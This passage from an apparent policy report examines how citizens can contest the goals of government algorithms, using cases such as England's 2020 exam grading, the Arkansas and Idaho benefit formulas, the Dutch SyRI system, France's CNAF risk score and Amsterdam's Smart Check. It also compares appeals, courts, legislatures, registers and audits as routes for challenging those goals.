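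Appeals against single grades couldn't have solved the problem, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a school has ten physics students, and in past years one in ten got an A. This year their teachers think three deserve one. A model that sticks to the past distribution gives an A only to the student ranked first. If the second student proves that she should have been first, she gets the A and the student above her loses it. The real model was less rigid, but the aim of holding the distribution steady had a similar effect nationally. A different rule, such as lowering every school's predicted grades by the same proportion, might have been fairer to state schools. It would still have disappointed many students, because the government wanted fewer high grades than the teachers had predicted.

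Students received their results on 13 August. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, called the system "robust" and "dependable", but students protested, and on 17 August the government let them have their teachers' grades where these were higher. The government thereby gave up the goal of keeping the distribution of grades steady. That goal was reasonable, because universities and employers compare applicants from different years, but the public decided that it mattered less than treating that year's students fairly.

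Pamuk stresses that the algorithm was lawful. The education secretary had authorised it, and it didn't discriminate on any ground the law prohibits. The public objected on political grounds, mainly that the system again favoured private schools over state schools. Officials had explained what they were trying to achieve and which schools lost out, so people could connect the goal to its effects. The head of Ofqual and the most senior civil servant at the education department resigned, but the education secretary kept his post.

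The students had advantages that the cleaner lacks. They all got their results on the same morning and could compare them, and the government already had the teachers' grades to use instead. Benefit decisions arrive one at a time, and the people who receive them rarely know one another.

### Who contests, and how organisations resist

Most challenges take much longer. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 cases in which people made specific demands of those responsible for an AI system or a similar algorithm. It identifies four kinds of challenger: individuals who had suffered harm, public-interest groups, workers and professional bodies, and regulators. Regulators usually hold power over others, but the paper includes them because they can also struggle to enforce their decisions. The American company Clearview AI, for example, has largely avoided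 paying European privacy fines by arguing that it has no presence in Europe.

Organisations resisted challenges to their algorithms in six main ways. Some denied responsibility, as when the software company Workday argued that employers, not its screening tools, made the hiring decisions. Some played down the harm. When Arkansas used an algorithm to set hours of home care, officials pointed to people who had gained hours, although nearly half of recipients had lost a substantial number. Others tried to restrict who could challenge them, defended the algorithm as more objective than people, or kept it secret. Others made small concessions while delaying larger changes. Arkansas, for example, adjusted the hours of individual plaintiffs but resisted an audit of the whole system. It eventually abandoned the algorithm after lawsuits and a public outcry.

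In Idaho, a dispute over the state's formula for setting Medicaid budgets continued for years after the challengers won. The state claimed the formula was a trade secret. The people affected argued that they had been given no fair chance to contest cuts to their budgets, and in 2017 they secured a commitment to replace the formula. By 2026, some fourteen years after the dispute began, the state still hadn't fully replaced it.

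People sometimes successfully challenge a system's goal before the system causes harm. In 2019 a coalition of 26 organisations persuaded San Francisco's legislature to ban the city's use of facial recognition, by eight votes to one. The coalition objected to the surveillance itself, so it didn't ask for more accurate matches. In a separate dispute, the chatbot company Character.AI restricted minors' access to its chats even before any of the families suing it had won a remedy.

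Pi and colleagues attribute the quickest successes, including England's, to immediate, easily traced harm combined with a cheap alternative. They relied on public sources and chose well-documented disputes, so their cases probably leave out people whose complaints failed without a journalist noticing. The cases therefore can't show how often challenges succeed.

### Six conditions for a real challenge

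In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) calls for a procedure with accessible challenges, impartial review and effective redress, including published timelines and remedies that correct rules as well as individual outcomes. A challenge to a goal needs a forum with even wider powers, and the contested cases suggest further protections. Together, these requirements form six conditions, each removing an obstacle that challengers have faced in practice.

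| Condition | What it would mean in the benefit office | An obstacle it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Claimants learn that the office averages income, and why | New York's police denied having a relationship with Clearview AI, until reporters showed otherwise |
| Standing | A claimant or a claimants' group has the right to bring the challenge | Arkansas argued that people had to exhaust the agency's own appeals before going to court |
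| Usable reasons | The office states the facts, the rule and the ranking of goals in terms people can dispute | Idaho called its formula a trade secret |
| A forum able to change the goal | Whoever hears the case can change the minister's ranking or make her reconsider it | Arkansas offered changes to individual cases only |
| Protection meanwhile | Claimants keep a basic income, and suffer no reprisals, until the challenge ends | Amazon continued monitoring its workers while it appealed against a fine for doing so |
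| An answer in time | The office replies, and acts on the result, before the harm is irreversible | Idaho's reform remained unfinished nine years after the settlement |

Strength in one condition doesn't make up for weakness in another. The cleaner gains little from a perfect explanation if nobody can change the rule, or from a powerful forum if she loses her home before it meets. Pi and colleagues similarly found that, in their cases, even a strong coalition couldn't make up for the lack of a way to enforce the result.

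An ordinary appeal could give the cleaner notice, standing, reasons, a temporary payment and a quick answer. It would work well for correcting her payslip, but not for contesting the goal if the official who heard it could change only her file. England's students reached a government that could change the goal and got an answer in four days, but they did so through public pressure. They had no procedure that a smaller or less visible group could have used. Courts, legislatures and citizens' panels offer more regular routes, but they differ in which of the six conditions they meet.

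## Courts and administrative law as routes to contest goals

A court has to hear anyone who brings a proper legal case, however small or unpopular the group behind it. It can correct a decision about one person, strike down the rule behind that decision or stop a whole system. Judges change a system's goals far less often, and most legal rights specific to automated decisions apply only to individual cases.

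### What appeals leave in place

Suppose the benefit office adopts a rule that wrongly cuts 100,000 awards. If 2% of the claimants appeal and 80% of the appeals succeed, the office corrects 1,600 awards and leaves 98,400 wrong. Even if ten times as many people appealed and won at the same rate, 84,000 awards would stay wrong. The office also has little financial reason to drop the rule. If each cut is worth $100 a month, the office pays back $160,000 a month to the people who won and keeps $9.84 million a month.

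Medicare Advantage, the privately run part of US public health insurance for older and disabled people, shows the same pattern on a larger scale. Insurers require prior authorisation for many treatments, meaning they must approve the care before the patient receives it. They may use AI to review requests, but the published figures don't separate those cases. The 2024 figures below come from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), and the last two rows are calculated from them.

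| | Imagined benefit office | Medicare Advantage, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts or refusals | 100,000 | 4.1 million |
| Share appealed | 2% | 11.5% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded, at least in part | 80% | 80.7% |
| Cuts or refusals corrected | 1,600 | about 380,000 |
| Cuts or refusals left in place | 98,400 | about 3.7 million |

Many of the 3.7 million refusals may have been right. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and KFF notes that some successful appeals may only have supplied missing documents. But the chance that anyone re-examines a refusal also depends heavily on the insurer. Patients appealed 1.6% of refusals at Kaiser and 19.9% at CVS.

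*Where prior authorization stands*, from Becker's, reports newer figures for 2025, with a refusal rate of 12% and a success rate on appeal of 67%. These figures come from a different set of disclosures, which LeadingAge says cover 14 companies, so the change doesn't show that insurers became stricter.

Appeals would do more good if agencies learned from them. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Machine*, recommend that agencies monitor how many decisions people challenge and why, because a high rate may mean that the system should be redesigned or shut down. But nothing forces an agency to draw that conclusion. Robodebt continued despite numerous tribunal defeats, and an agency can concede a strong appeal before it sets a precedent.

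Language models could raise the appeal rate by helping people write their case. Boughey (2026) observes in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that these models have already drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. Extra appeals would mean longer waits unless there were more staff to hear them.

### European rights against automated decisions

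Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally forbids organisations from making solely automated decisions about a person that have legal or similarly serious effects. It allows exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards. If the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A benefit office would normally rely on a law, in which case Article 22 leaves the safeguards to the lawmakers.

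The *SCHUFA* judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, issued in December 2023, made it harder for an organisation to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off each result. A woman had failed to get a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise only the lender would have to give her an explanation, which SCHUFA could provide but the lender couldn't.

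Landau and colleagues reach the same conclusion from American practice. If a programme's rules bar loans to anyone with a score of 580 or less, an official who reads the score and refuses the loan hasn't really made the decision.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held in February 2025 that the customer was entitled to a clear account of the procedure and principles that the credit company had actually applied to their data. Giving the customer a complex formula would not be enough, but showing how far different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims a trade secret has to show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much to disclose.

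An explanation of that kind could help the cleaner find the misread payslip, but it wouldn't give her a way to challenge averaging as a policy. Verfassungsblog's *Proactive Contestation of AI Decision-making* (2022) says that Article 22 serves the person whose data an organisation processes, and that the GDPR's drafters didn't design it as a tool for public scrutiny. According to *Décisions automatisées*, France's data-protection regulator, CNIL, fined Uber nearly €825 million over automated decisions. But French law doesn't let CNIL fine the state.

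The EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation. Under Article 86, people harmed by a decision based on a high-risk AI system can ask whoever used the system to explain its role and the main elements of the decision. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. An amending law postponed the duties for these systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Claimants can't safely count on Article 86 before then, because it appears to depend on the rules that classify systems as high-risk, which were also postponed. They could still argue that it already applies, since it is in a different chapter from the postponed duties.

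The United Kingdom has moved away from the EU's general ban. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, organisations may generally automate significant decisions that don't use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision, hear their side, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the result. These safeguards apply only if the decision had no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations about what counts as such involvement. The government can therefore help decide when benefit claimants have these rights against it.

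### Due process in the United States

American claimants have a constitutional right to due process before the government takes away a benefit the law entitles them to. The Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that a welfare office must offer a hearing before it stops someone's payments. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court allowed the government to stop disability payments before holding a full hearing.

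Landau and colleagues explain that the procedure a person can expect depends on the programme's own law and on a balancing test. A court considers how much the person stands to lose, how likely a wrong decision is, how much an extra safeguard would help, and what it would cost the government. The cleaner would have a strong case for keeping her payments until a hearing, because she has little other income and a person could spot the misread payslip in minutes. The test wouldn't help her argue that accuracy should matter more than recovering money, because that is a question of policy and the test covers only procedure.

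The same authors make 17 recommendations, which grew out of a January 2024 workshop with officials, companies and claimants' lawyers. Several would let people challenge a system's rules more directly. Agencies would tell the public before deciding to automate, so that people could object to the whole system before it harmed anyone. Contractors couldn't use trade secrecy to block a challenge. A system's own criteria could never replace those in the law. For example, if a statute guarantees medically necessary care, a patient could rely on evidence of necessity that wasn't included in the software's assessment.

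Landau and colleagues' demand for reproducibility would be hard for AI agents to meet, because the office would have to be able to rerun a contested case and get the same result from the same inputs. An agent that allows an employer seven days to reply in one case and ten in another would fail unless the office had kept the exact model version, its settings and a full log. They accept that some AI techniques may be incompatible with contestability and say that agencies shouldn't use those where people have a right to challenge the decision.

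Only a small part of the list concerns goals, such as the recommendation that officials be clear about whether they want a system to enrol more people in a programme or fewer. The recommendations were meant to build on an executive order by President Biden that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The constitutional right doesn't depend on that order, but nothing now obliges agencies to adopt the rest.

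### Arkansas and Idaho

Some lawsuits have removed a rule for everyone it covered. In 2016 Arkansas stopped letting nurses use their judgement to set disabled people's hours of home care and instead used an algorithm that sorted people into groups with fixed hours. State law requires an agency to publish a proposed rule and invite comments. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order against the algorithm. The court found that the department had probably failed to meet that requirement, because its public notice hadn't made clear that an algorithm would replace the nurses' judgement. A lower court struck down the rule in 2018.

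This reasoning let claimants win without proving that the algorithm was inaccurate or unfair. It also left the department free to adopt the same algorithm again after giving proper notice. The people affected would have had a chance to object beforehand, but the department would have decided what to do with their comments.

In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a federal court in Idaho examined the formula the state used to set Medicaid budgets for the care of adults with developmental disabilities. Adults whose budgets had been cut challenged the cuts, and in 2016 the judge ruled that the state had violated due process because the formula was built on unreliable data, the resulting budgets were arbitrary, and the appeal process didn't give people a fair way to correct them. He required better testing as well as better procedures. Earlier orders had protected people from the cuts while the case continued.

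Idaho's claimants got a stricter review than those in Arkansas, because the state couldn't fix the problem by republishing the same formula with better notice. But the court didn't decide how much Idaho should spend on care, so a reliable formula could satisfy it while distributing the same total or less.

### The Dutch fraud-detection system

The District Court of The Hague went further in February 2020, when it struck down the legal basis of a whole system, SyRI ("system risk indication"). SyRI let Dutch authorities combine personal data, including records on work, taxes, housing and benefits, to flag people who might be committing fraud. Civil-rights groups and a trade union sued without waiting for a claimant to lose money.

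The court applied Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which allows a government to interfere with private life only if it has a legitimate aim and strikes a fair balance between that aim and the intrusion. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate and important aim, but it found the balance unfair because the state kept the risk model and its indicators secret and didn't tell people it had flagged them. Outsiders couldn't check whether the system was accurate, or whether it discriminated against the poorer neighbourhoods where the authorities had used it.

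The government didn't appeal, and SyRI ended, but its goal survived. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a wider law, which critics had nicknamed "Super SyRI", on data-sharing between public bodies and sometimes private ones.

### France's family-benefits score

A similar case before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, concerns the CNAF, the national fund that pays family benefits and income support to 13.8 million households. Every month an algorithm scores each household for risk of overpayment. An employee then decides whether to check the household, which can involve visiting the home or questioning neighbours.

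The digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net spent years getting the information it needed to sue. When it asked for the source code, the CNAF refused, saying publication would help fraudsters. In December 2022 a commission on access to public documents advised that the current version could stay secret but that the CNAF should release old ones. The CNAF handed over versions from 2011 and 2014 with parts blacked out, according to an interview in Viva Magazine, *La Quadrature du Net dénonce l'algorithme de la CNAF*. The group used them to simulate scores for different kinds of household.

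Fifteen organisations went to court in October 2024. La Quadrature du Net's *Requête introductive d'instance* challenges the CNAF's refusal to stop scoring every claimant, rather than any single check. The English version, *Application instituting proceedings* (2024), argues that the scoring has no legal basis, uses too much personal data, breaches Article 22 and discriminates directly and indirectly.

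The argument about indirect discrimination rests partly on the CNAF's own figures for 2024, reproduced in Clubic's *France Travail veut utiliser l'IA pour profiler des millions de demandeurs d'emploi*. People on the RSA, France's minimum income, were 13% of claimants but faced 51% of the checks the algorithm prompted. Single-parent families were 16% of claimants and faced 49%. France's rights ombudsperson told the court that a "presumption of indirect discrimination" seemed established, according to Génération-NT's *L'algorithme de la CAF est désormais dans le viseur de 25 organisations*.

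The CNAF replies that errors are more common in these benefits because officials recalculate them every quarter from income that claimants declare. In Clubic's *Oui, la CAF a ouvert son algorithme, mais la transparence s'arrête là*, it argues that removing the benefits from the model would make the model miss the cases where most mistakes occur. The CNAF also says that the algorithm prompts under 1% of its checks, which could still be up to 315,000 of the 31.5 million it made in 2024. The court has to decide whether finding more overpayments justifies checking poor households so much more often.

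*SCHUFA* left the exceptions to Article 22 in place, so Génération-NT overstates the ruling when it says the EU court banned all automated scoring with a significant effect on people's lives. For the ban to apply, the French judges would also have to find that staff rely strongly on the score when they open a check, and that a check is serious enough to count as a decision.

The CNAF changed the system during the case. On 15 January 2026 it published the code of a new model, but not the training data. Five days later it still defended the secrecy of the current code in a brief to the court, according to La Quadrature du Net. The new model still gives higher scores to people on the RSA. Ten more organisations joined the case that month, and La Quadrature du Net (2026) called on the Conseil d'État to refer it to the EU's Court of Justice. La Quadrature du Net also cited an internal study from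 2025 in which, by its reading, the CNAF acknowledged the discrimination. Solidaires (2026), one of the trade unions involved, reported that a hearing was likely in the spring. No ruling appears to have followed by early December.

Even a complete victory in court might not change the model's focus on overpayments, which ignores families who receive too little. When members of the CNAF's ethics committee asked about this choice, they were told that claimants or staff eventually correct 90% of underpayments but only 40% of overpayments, according to minutes published by the CNAF. That is a reason to look for overpayments if the aim is to find the most uncorrected errors, but the remaining 10% of underpayments might matter more if the aim is to prevent hardship. The court could order the CNAF to stop scoring everyone or drop a variable, but it is unlikely to order a search for underpaid families.

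In November 2026 La Quadrature du Net opened a second case, challenging both the protocols and the statutory provisions that let the police and benefit offices exchange information. The group says the police trigger several thousand benefit checks a year in this way and need only suspect someone of fraud to do so. If the constitutional part of the case succeeds, the government will need parliament to pass a new law before it can resume the exchanges on the same basis.

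### Duties on agencies

Some governments place duties on their own agencies, so that scrutiny can start before anyone sues. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, requires agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it and, where appropriate, offer people a timely human review and an appeal. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system, though their chief AI officers can grant waivers. The memo replaced a 2024 version that had also required agencies to notify people of adverse decisions involving AI. Without notice, people may never know there is anything to appeal, and few of the high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory had an established appeal process.

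Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has applied to federal departments since 2019, has stricter notice requirements. Before launching a system, a department completes a questionnaire that assigns the system one of four impact levels, and then publishes the result. The department must tell people that it will automate all or part of a decision, explain the outcome and tell them how to challenge it. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. The questionnaire covers a project's aims and trade-offs, so it can reveal a goal, but the department that chose the goal fills it in.

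Both instruments are internal government policy, so a claimant generally can't sue to enforce them, and the next administration can rewrite them without a legislative vote. Australia's delayed legislation would put such duties into law. The government's consultation paper discussed safeguards such as testing before launch, notice to the people affected and a right to have decisions reviewed.

### Why judges leave goals to politics

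According to the *Bilan d’activité 2025 du Conseil d’État*, the Conseil d'État decides disputes between citizens and the administration "en droit", or on points of law. Other courts accept a similar limit. If judges could replace a minister's goals with their own, voters couldn't remove the people who chose those goals. Judges also see one dispute at a time, so a court that ordered more money for home care wouldn't have to take it from the budgets for schools or hospitals.

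Judges therefore often ask only whether a choice was clearly unreasonable. In February 2026 the Conseil d'État reviewed an interior ministry circular that set the population threshold above which officials assign political labels in elections. According to its case-law digest (Conseil d'État, 2026), it checked the threshold only for manifest error. Under that standard, a judge would probably accept either of the two fraud thresholds described earlier, including the one under which a missed overpayment counts as worse than about 16 wrongful investigations, but might reject a ratio of 10,000 to one.

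Courts cannot review some government choices at all. In June the same court held that it had no jurisdiction over the president's decision to lend the Bayeux Tapestry to Britain, because the loan was part of France's foreign relations (Conseil d'État, 2026).

### When courts go further

Proportionality lets judges examine a policy more closely by asking whether it has a legitimate aim, whether it helps to achieve that aim, whether a milder measure would do, and whether the benefit justifies the harm. If the benefit office defends its demand for a full year of payslips as a way to stop fraud, a judge could accept the aim and still reject the rule, because the office could get the same figures from employers without stopping anyone's payments.

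In 2026, France's constitutional court struck down a ban on social media for children under 15. It recognised the aim of protecting children but found the ban unnecessary and disproportionate, according to La Tecnica della Scuola's *Social vietati ai minori di 15 anni*. President Macron immediately asked his prime minister to draft a new version. Proportionality review can rule out one way of pursuing a goal and make the government reconsider, but it rarely makes a government give up the goal.

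Judges can also hold a public body to the basic duties of its service. In May 2026 the Conseil d'État ordered the French state to guarantee normal access to the online platform where foreigners apply for residence permits, according to its *Public services* (2026). Several organisations had brought the case, and the order covered the service as a whole rather than individual applications.

Courts come closest to changing a goal when a minister departs from the purpose of a statute. In 2018 the US health department let Arkansas require some adults on Medicaid to work, study or volunteer, and more than 18,000 people lost their coverage. A federal appeals court set the approval aside in *Gresham v. Azar* (2020). The court reasoned that Congress had created Medicaid mainly to provide health coverage, and that the health secretary had relied on other aims without properly considering how many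 people would lose it. If the stated purpose of the act that provides the cleaner's benefit is to support people on low incomes, she could similarly argue that the minister had no power to put recovering money above paying people correctly.

Such a victory lasts only as long as the statute it relies on. The Supreme Court vacated the *Gresham* judgment as moot after a new administration withdrew the approval, and in 2025 Congress wrote a work requirement into the Medicaid law. Challengers can no longer defeat that requirement by arguing that it conflicts with the law's older purpose.

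Stronger review can shift control over goals to judges, who are also a small group that voters can't easily remove. A court that freely reranked a minister's goals would be directing government without much accountability for it. Purpose limits avoid most of this problem because the judge enforces a ranking the legislature has already made. Proportionality avoids less of it because its last step requires the judge to weigh benefits against harms.

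### Scoring the routes

The table shows how well each route meets the six conditions for a real challenge. The ratings are rough judgements based mainly on the cases above, and courts in other countries might do better or worse.

| Route | Highest level it usually reaches | Notice | Standing | Usable reasons | Forum able to change the goal | Protection meanwhile | Answer in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
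| Individual appeal | Decision | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Varies | Often |
| GDPR rights | Decision | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No | Varies |
| Suit over public notice (Arkansas) | Rule | No | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
| Due process suit (Idaho) | Rule | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Human-rights suit (SyRI) | System | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Suit over a statute's purpose (Medicaid) | Goal, if a minister set it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
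| Duties on agencies (US, Canada) | System | Varies | No | Varies | Partly | No | Yes, before launch |

Lawsuits that challenge more than a single decision tend to take longer. The judgment against SyRI came six years after the law that authorised the system, and the French case has been in court for more than two years. A benefit office that decides a million claims a year could make several million decisions under a contested rule before a judge ruled on it. Temporary orders reduce the harm, as they did in Arkansas and Idaho, but a judge who grants one has to act before hearing all the evidence and may delay a sound policy.

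These cases also need money and expertise. Verfassungsblog points out that groups that want to change a rule usually have to find a specific instance of harm that a court will recognise, and that few organisations outside established civil-society networks can do this. Critics add that nobody elected these groups to represent the public. Legal aid for claimants' associations would partly answer this criticism, because the people affected could then choose which cases to bring.

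More money for a legal challenge would not help either if a statute states the disputed goal openly and respects constitutional rights. If the legislature had ranked recovering money above paying people correctly, the cleaner's lawyers could still contest how the office applied that ranking, but she would have to persuade the legislature to change the ranking itself.

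## Legislatures, public participation and votes as routes to contest goals

If the legislature changes the ranking of goals in the act that governs the cleaner's benefit, the minister has to obey. But the cleaner can't start that process herself. She needs a legislator to propose the change and a majority to vote for it.

### Writing the objective into law

Acts usually state a goal and leave the executive to set the system's objective. France's parliament settled more than usual before the 2024 Paris Olympics. A 2023 law let the authorities test software that scans camera footage for danger at large events. It banned facial recognition and set the trial to expire on 31 March 2025. But the government still chose the objective, by listing in a decree the eight things the software could look for, including abandoned objects and overcrowding.

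A legislature could go further and set a numerical limit in the act. In the earlier fraud example, setting A wrongly flagged four claimants for each overpayment it caught, and setting B wrongly flagged more than eight. If the act allowed at most five wrongly flagged claimants per overpayment caught, B would be illegal and a claimants' association could ask a court to stop it. But legislators may pick a bad number and take years to correct it.

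With an expiry date, the minister needs a majority to keep the averaging of incomes, instead of the cleaner's allies needing one to end it. When the French government wanted to extend its video trial to 2027, it had to go back to parliament. It first used a bill on transport security, but the constitutional court struck out the extension in April 2025 because it had too little to do with the rest of the bill. The government then put an extension into a bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics.

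Renewing an expiring law can become routine, but it at least gives critics a vote. In April 2024 the US House of Representatives debated renewing a law that lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications. An amendment requiring a warrant to search that material for Americans' messages failed in a 212–212 tie, but critics did get the law renewed for two years instead of five.

### What a register lets people do

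A public register lists the AI systems a government uses. Officials decide what goes in, and an entry doesn't oblige them to change anything. Canada's government released its first federal register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, which came from 42 of the more than 200 federal departments and agencies. Departments use about 86% of the systems internally, but such systems can still affect outsiders. For example, one of the border agency's tools flags high-risk travellers and goods, and draws on 28 banks of personal data.

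Many entries give aims such as reducing workload or clearing a backlog, but they rarely explain how staff learn to interpret a system's output or recognise its failures. Nearly a quarter don't specify the data practices. Das and colleagues conclude that the register risks offering "visibility without contestability". They studied the entries rather than the systems, so some departments may have good training or complaint procedures that a traveller reading the register wouldn't find out about.

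Other governments have similar gaps. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) proposes asking four questions of any rule or plan: who is affected, what harm officials track, where a person can complain, and who has the authority to correct the problem. A government can answer the first two for its own use, but the cleaner needs answers to the last two to get a problem corrected.

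They applied these questions to North Carolina, using interviews with nine members of the state's AI council and 49 documents from 19 states. North Carolina requires its agencies to keep inventories of AI systems and to notify people whom AI may affect. But the policy that requires this notice also states that it creates no enforceable right. If an agency forgets to notify a benefits claimant, its superiors can complain, but the claimant has only the ordinary right to appeal a benefit decision.

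The state's July 2026 plan has 25 recommendations, each with an owner and a date. It recommends telling benefit claimants about AI by March 2027, but for the state's own systems it names no law or agency rule that would give them a right. One council member said that "the strategic roadmap has recommendations, the budget has mandates". Gaikwad and colleagues see a risk that inventories and published plans will build public trust before anyone can use them to challenge a decision, but they haven't shown that this is happening. If officials started citing the plan as proof of protection or as a reason to delay legislation, that would be evidence.

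Inventories can at least outlast a change of government. Washington's requirement has survived changes of president since 2020, unlike the duty to notify people.

A register would be more useful if each entry named the people affected and the place to appeal, as Gaikwad and colleagues recommend. In *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025) similarly say that published information has to connect with people's lives and help them act. The cleaner could then learn from an entry on the benefit office that the office averages income, and which committee can change that.

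### Impact assessments and auditors

An impact assessment requires an agency to predict a system's harms before launch, when the plan is still easy to drop, so it could lead the agency to abandon a bad goal. But, as with Canada's questionnaire, the agency normally assesses its own plan, and a claimant usually can't make it act on the findings.

National audit offices are more independent. They can see internal files and choose most of their own topics. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms and found that only three met its basic requirements. Two years later it counted 433 AI systems in central government, of which about 5% appeared in the national algorithm register.

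However, auditors generally don't question goals. Britain's National Audit Act 1983 doesn't entitle the auditor to question the merits of a department's policy objectives. An auditor could still report that the benefit office spends nine-tenths of its checking time on overpayments, although the purpose of the benefit act is to support people on low incomes. That would expose a gap between the goal and the system's objective. The legislature would have to close the gap, because audit recommendations don't bind the minister.

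### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried nearly all of these safeguards on Smart Check, a welfare algorithm it began designing in 2019, and also consulted the people it would affect. At the time, caseworkers read each welfare application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong, according to figures a city official gave for the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted fewer investigations and a higher share that found errors. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

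The model gave each application a risk score based on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits, but not gender or nationality. The designers chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

In late 2021 the city presented the plan to its Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. The council objected to the plan's purpose as well as its design. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should end it. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's data to find them was disproportionate. The city removed age and some other variables but continued the experiment.

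The model did badly on its first bias test, in May 2022. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that later tested the model with the city's help, published the results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
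| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |

The last row reverses the others. If one group really has more applications that need investigating, an imperfect model generally can't treat the groups equally on all of these measures, so somebody has to choose among them. The city chose the second row to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. Shen, Cabrera and colleagues (2020) had argued in *Public(s)-in-the-Loop* that groups with competing interests should debate such choices together, even if they never agree. Amsterdam's Participation Council had stopped taking part by the time the city made its choice.

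To correct the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave cases that needed investigation less weight if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and more weight if the applicant had a Western one. It did the reverse for cases that didn't need investigation. The gap in wrongful flags between the two groups almost disappeared. But on another measure, the model became less fair to full-time parents, a group the correction wasn't designed to protect.

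The city then used the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. This time the bias ran in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants fared worse than others. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations mostly rose and that the chance of finding a real problem barely changed. The city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, reports instead that the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The disagreement is hard to resolve because, according to Lighthouse, the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city couldn't compare the two during the pilot.

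Lighthouse thinks the threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases needed investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. A higher threshold would have reduced investigations, but it wouldn't have explained why the bias reversed.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023 because the city couldn't rule out discrimination. Elected councillors had learned of the project only that March, when it had already been under way for years. They endorsed his decision in April 2024. The city put the project's cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants, according to the Pulitzer Center.

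Amsterdam deserves credit for testing the system, sharing the results and stopping. But it stopped because the system was biased. The Participation Council had objected to the system's purpose 20 months earlier, and the city kept searching for incorrect applications. Caseworkers resumed that work, though the city's own analysis had found them more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who had advised the city, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied, a question that the bias tests couldn't have been used to settle.

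The other safeguards didn't address the system's purpose either. The city did data-protection and human-rights assessments and used the Court of Audit's framework for algorithms. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry lists Smart Check as out of use. But the entry, last changed in September 2025, still describes the model as better than staff at picking applications to investigate and fairer on almost all sensitive characteristics.

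The Participation Council no longer exists. Amsterdam's city government repealed the ordinance it was based on (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The repeal proposal was dated 12 December 2023, about two weeks after the pilot ended, but the timing doesn't show that the two were connected. The city's rules for a later advisory council bar former members of the Participation Council from joining (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025).

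A better appeals process might not have won over the people Smart Check was meant to screen. A study described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* found that a hypothetical right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in welfare AI only slightly and did not change their basic rejection of it.

### Public input to the rules of AI models

A developer's training affects how the benefit office's agents judge claims, so the written rules used in that training matter too. Some developers have asked the public about these rules. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them through Polis, a program that looks for statements that different opinion groups agree on. Taiwan had already used Polis in vTaiwan,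 its public consultation process.

The researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a set of rules, about half of which overlapped in content with Anthropic's own. They trained one small model on each set. The model trained on the public's rules showed less bias on a test covering nine social characteristics, and the two models performed about equally well in language and mathematics. Anthropic kept its own rules for its commercial models, but in 2024 it added a principle on respecting disability rights that came from the experiment.

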